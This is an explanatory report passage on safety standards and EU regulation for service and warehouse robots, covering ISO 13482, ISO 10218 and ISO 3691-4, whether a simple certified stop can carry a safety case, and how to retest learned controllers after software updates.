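Several standards cover robots near people, and the type of robot determines which one applies. ISO (2024) leaves driverless industrial trucks to ISO 3691-4 in its draft standard for service robots, so ISO 3691-4 is the natural standard for the warehouse cart. A restaurant robot is a service robot, and ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots such as factory arms, excludes service robots in places open to the public (ISO, 2025).

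| Document | Robots it covers | Status | Is simulation accepted as evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | 2014 edition current; revision at final-draft stage | Not settled by the public text |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | Published February 2025 | Not settled by the public text |
| ISO 3691-4:2023 | Driverless industrial trucks | 2023 edition current | Not settled by the public text |
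| Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | Machinery in the EU, including most robots | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Its definitions mention testing, without specifying physical or simulated |
| Planned ISO humanoid standard | Humanoids that could fall on someone | Expected by mid-2028 | No published text yet |

ISO sells its standards; the second part of ISO 10218, for example, costs 227 Swiss francs (ISO, 2025). The free pages describe which robots a standard covers but give little detail about which evidence an assessor will accept. The contents list of the ISO 13482 draft includes sections on verifying autonomous decisions and navigation, and an annex with an example of how to evaluate braking distance. A maker who plans to rely on simulated runs should therefore agree with the assessor on their use as evidence before generating thousands of them.

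The revision of ISO 13482 has been slow. The edition that will replace the 2014 one, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, reached the final draft stage in July 2025, according to ISO's catalogue. ISO is also working on requirements common to service and industrial robots, in working draft 25874.

Unlike these voluntary standards, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) is legally binding. It sets health and safety requirements for machinery, which it defines broadly enough to include a robot that lacks only its application software. It excludes machines designed for temporary research use in laboratories. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for workplace safety, the Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, the older Machinery Directive applies.

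A maker can show compliance more easily by following a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially listed for this purpose. Authorities then presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The EU listed ISO 10218:2025 on 7 September 2026, according to Matthias Umbreit of ISO's robotics committee in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. That listing is under the old directive, which has only about four and a half months left to run. The ISO 13482 draft has annexes relating it to both the old law and the new one.

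The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that need an independent assessment, not just the maker's own. One is safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and another is machinery with such systems built in. It is debatable whether this wording covers a neural network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale.

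When the Commission considers changing these categories, it must look at recorded harm, serious close calls and at least four years of accident data. Simulated failures are not listed, but the Commission must also take account of any other relevant information.

A 2026 amendment exempts machinery from the EU AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a French guide. In principle, robot makers will not need a separate assessment under that act.

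### Can a simple stop carry the safety case?

Whether a learned controller needs independent assessment depends partly on whether it performs a safety function. Many makers would prefer to leave safety to a simple, certified stop, so that nobody has to prove the controller safe. Michael Bearman argues for this approach in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026).

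The best argument for a separate stop is that engineers can show it to be extremely reliable. According to Umbreit, ISO 10218:2025 requires industrial robots to have a protective stop, with a default reliability grade of "performance level d". ISO 13849-1 defines this grade as less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Engineers can support that figure for a few well-understood parts by combining their known failure rates and adding backup circuits. Supporting it for a learned controller by testing alone would take about three million hours without a failure, or more than 340 years.

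A separate stop also makes updates easier, because the evidence for it remains valid even if engineers retrain the controller every week, as long as the cart's top speed, load and brakes stay the same. The stop can also catch many of the controller's mistakes. In the ANYbotics pilot, it ended 42% of the older controller's simulated runs.

EU law similarly distinguishes safety from ordinary operation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, explains that an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is meant solely for automation or efficiency. A maker could therefore present the navigation software as automation and the stop as the safety function, although this explanation applies to the AI Act and not to the Machinery Regulation's own definition.

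Critics reply that a stop protects people only if the robot senses them in time, and the person behind the shelf appears too late. Performance level d covers failures such as a broken relay, but nothing breaks in that collision. The distances built into a stop also depend on assumptions about people. ISO warns in the ISO 13482 draft that standard figures for how fast people approach machinery may not suit children or elderly people.

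In this cart, the controller prevents the collision at the shelf end by slowing the cart down beforehand. The Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that fulfils a protective measure against a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. Slowing down at shelf ends seems to fit this definition. If so, part of the safety function is in the controller after all.

The engineers could move the speed limit into the certified part of the system. If the cart never exceeded 0.25 m/s, the highest "reduced speed" that ISO 10218 allows for an industrial robot, it would stop within about 11 cm. But it would take two minutes to travel a 30 m aisle instead of 25 seconds. Limiting the speed only near shelves would save time, but then the certified system would need the cart's position, and the positioning software would need the same level of proof.

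Stopping can also be dangerous. A humanoid robot, for example, may need power to stay upright. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in July 2026, the safety engineer Michele Silva warns that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". Some of these robots weigh almost 200 pounds (about 90 kg). Because of this risk, an ISO panel is working on the standard expected in 2028. The German maker Neura Robotics says its humanoid will try to regain its balance after a fault and, if it cannot, collapse onto itself. Other makers avoid the problem by using wheels.

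For a low, wheeled cart, stopping is usually the safest response, but a sudden stop could throw off a badly stacked load or leave the cart blocking a fire exit. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a wheeled robot for inspecting a nuclear store. The robot slows down when the radiation passes one limit and halts at a higher one. It then waits for recovery, so someone may have to enter the most radioactive area to fetch it.

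The third objection, that frequent stops tempt people to bypass the safety system, is plausible but has the least evidence. Umbreit reports that ISO 10218:2025 adds a "normal stop", partly to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. This shows that people use safety controls in unintended ways, but here they overuse a stop rather than disable one. The LAAS researchers did switch off a speed check because of false alarms, but in a simulation where nobody could get hurt. Neither case shows that warehouse workers would tamper with a scanner. Makers could collect better evidence by recording how often their robots stop unnecessarily and how often someone overrides them. The nuclear robot's designers prevent one kind of bypass by making the robot ignore the operator's commands once it has slowed down or halted because of radiation.

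Nvidia is promoting a less rigid separation between a robot's "safety brain" and its "functional brain". Amit Goel, who works on robotics at Nvidia, told the Wall Street Journal that the two need to communicate often. He said the company's new system for humanoids can interpret possible hazards, stop the robot when conditions are unsafe and otherwise let it keep working. In June 2026, Business Report summarised a Bloomberg article about Halos, Nvidia's framework for testing and monitoring robots, in which one system should be able to intervene if another misreads a situation. These are Nvidia's own claims, and neither report includes test results. A stop system that interprets its surroundings might avoid many unnecessary halts, but it would be more complex than an ordinary stop and therefore harder to certify.

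The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much a simple stop leaves for the controller to do, which differs from robot to robot. Generated tests can help measure this. Engineers can run each scenario with the stop off to find mistakes in the controller, then with the stop on to find the collisions that the stop cannot prevent. If a controller ignores a person standing in plain view, the robot hits them only when the stop is off, but it hits the person who steps out at 1.0 m in both runs. For collisions that happen in both runs, the safety case has to rely on something other than the stop, such as a lower speed or better visibility at shelf ends.

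### Retesting after a software change

A safety case describes one version of a robot, and robot software changes often. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite earlier research which found that engineers mostly update safety cases by hand, and that the work is expensive and prone to errors. They propose a more systematic process:

1. The engineers collect the software changes, incident reports, monitoring logs and any claims that events in operation have called into question.
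2. They classify each affected claim as valid, invalid or uncertain.
3. They decide whether each invalid or uncertain claim needs a new proof, simulation or manual review, giving priority to claims that matter most for safety and taking account of the cost.
4. They attach the new evidence and give the claim a new version number.

Suppose an update makes the cart slow down at shelf ends. Its brake measurements remain valid because the hardware is the same, but the results of its old runs at shelf ends are no longer valid. The claim that people walking behind the cart have time to react becomes uncertain.

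This sorting works less well for a learned controller. Retraining can change numbers throughout the neural network, so engineers cannot easily tell which behaviours have stayed the same. They may have to treat every claim about its behaviour as uncertain and rerun all the tests. Fast simulation makes this practical, at least for suites the size of ANYbotics', whose 400 scenarios run in under ten minutes.

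Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only part of their system. Their software automatically updates the diagram when the results of one type of mathematical analysis change, but engineers still link those of a second type by hand. The nuclear robot serves only as an example, so there is no evidence yet of how well the process would handle frequent updates to a working robot.

The law requires less than good engineering does. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change made after sale is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain further protective measures necessary, such as new guards that require changes to the safety control system. A planned update that slows the cart at shelf ends would not qualify, even though it invalidates many earlier test results.

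Rerunning the same scenarios can reveal what an update has broken, but it becomes a poor way to estimate safety once engineers have used those scenarios to improve the controller. Suppose a controller fails in 10% of all possible scenarios. A random suite of 400 exposes about 40 failures, and the engineers fix them all. Their fixes also prevent half of the failures in other scenarios, so the true failure rate falls to about 5%. The controller now passes all 400 tests, which would suggest a failure rate below 0.75% if the engineers had not already used those tests to make the fixes. A new random suite of 400 would expose about 20 more failures.

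Training on generated scenarios has the same effect, because the controller can learn to handle those particular layouts. Hodge and colleagues plan to train the controller further on their scenarios, then retest it with both old and new edge cases. The old ones will show whether the training fixed the known failures, and the new ones whether the improvement extends to other layouts. Makers could go further and have a separate team hide some scenarios from the developers until the final test. They would have to replace any that the developers then used to fix the controller.

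New scenarios from the same generator may still resemble the old ones. A controller could become good at avoiding obstacles only along the compass directions that the York models used most often. Hodge and colleagues suggest switching to a different language model, even partway through generation, to increase variety.
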